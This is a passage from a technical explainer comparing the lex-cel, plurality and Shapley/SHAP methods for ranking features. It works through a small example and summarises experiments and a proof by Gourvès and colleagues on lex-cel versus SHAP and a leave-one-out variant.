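Features 2 and 3 carry the same information. Lex-cel ranks feature 1 first because it belongs to all three of the best combinations, while features 2 and 3 belong to two each. Plurality picks feature 1 for the same reason. The best combinations have the same structure as the failing combinations of the briefing pipeline, with feature 1 in the place of C. But the Shapley value ranks feature 1 last, with a value of 2 compared with 4 each for features 2 and 3. Feature 1 adds only 3 points to a combination that already includes feature 2 or 3, and nothing by itself.

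Lex-cel's ranking is better for selecting features. Someone who can keep only two should choose feature 1 and one of the others, because features 2 and 3 together reach only 7. The Shapley ranking may be better for assigning blame. If the numbers measured damage, components 2 and 3 could each do 7 points of damage alone, while component 1 could do damage only in combination with one of them.

Gourvès and colleagues used lex-cel and SHAP to rank the features for each item in several public datasets. They kept the top k features fixed, randomly altered the rest 1,000 times and measured how accurate the predictions remained. Lex-cel did better than SHAP in the large majority of experiments, especially when the model predicted a number instead of a category. It was at least as good when k was small and consistently better when k was larger. Their paper gives no accuracy figures, so the size of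 the advantage is unknown.

They also tested a faster version that uses only the full set of features and the sets that lack one feature. It ranks features by their leave-one-out effects, and it also did better than SHAP. Gourvès and colleagues prove that the faster version and lex-cel give the same ranking if adding a feature never makes the predictions worse and no two of the sets that lack one feature score the same. Lex-cel compares features i and j by finding the best set that contains exactly one of them and ranking that feature higher. Under these conditions, that set is either all the features except i or all the features except j, so the feature whose absence does more harm ranks higher.

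When scores are precise enough to avoid ties, comparing lex-cel with SHAP is therefore nearly the same as comparing leave-one-out with SHAP. The comparison provides almost no evidence about plurality, which would select every feature in the single best combination.
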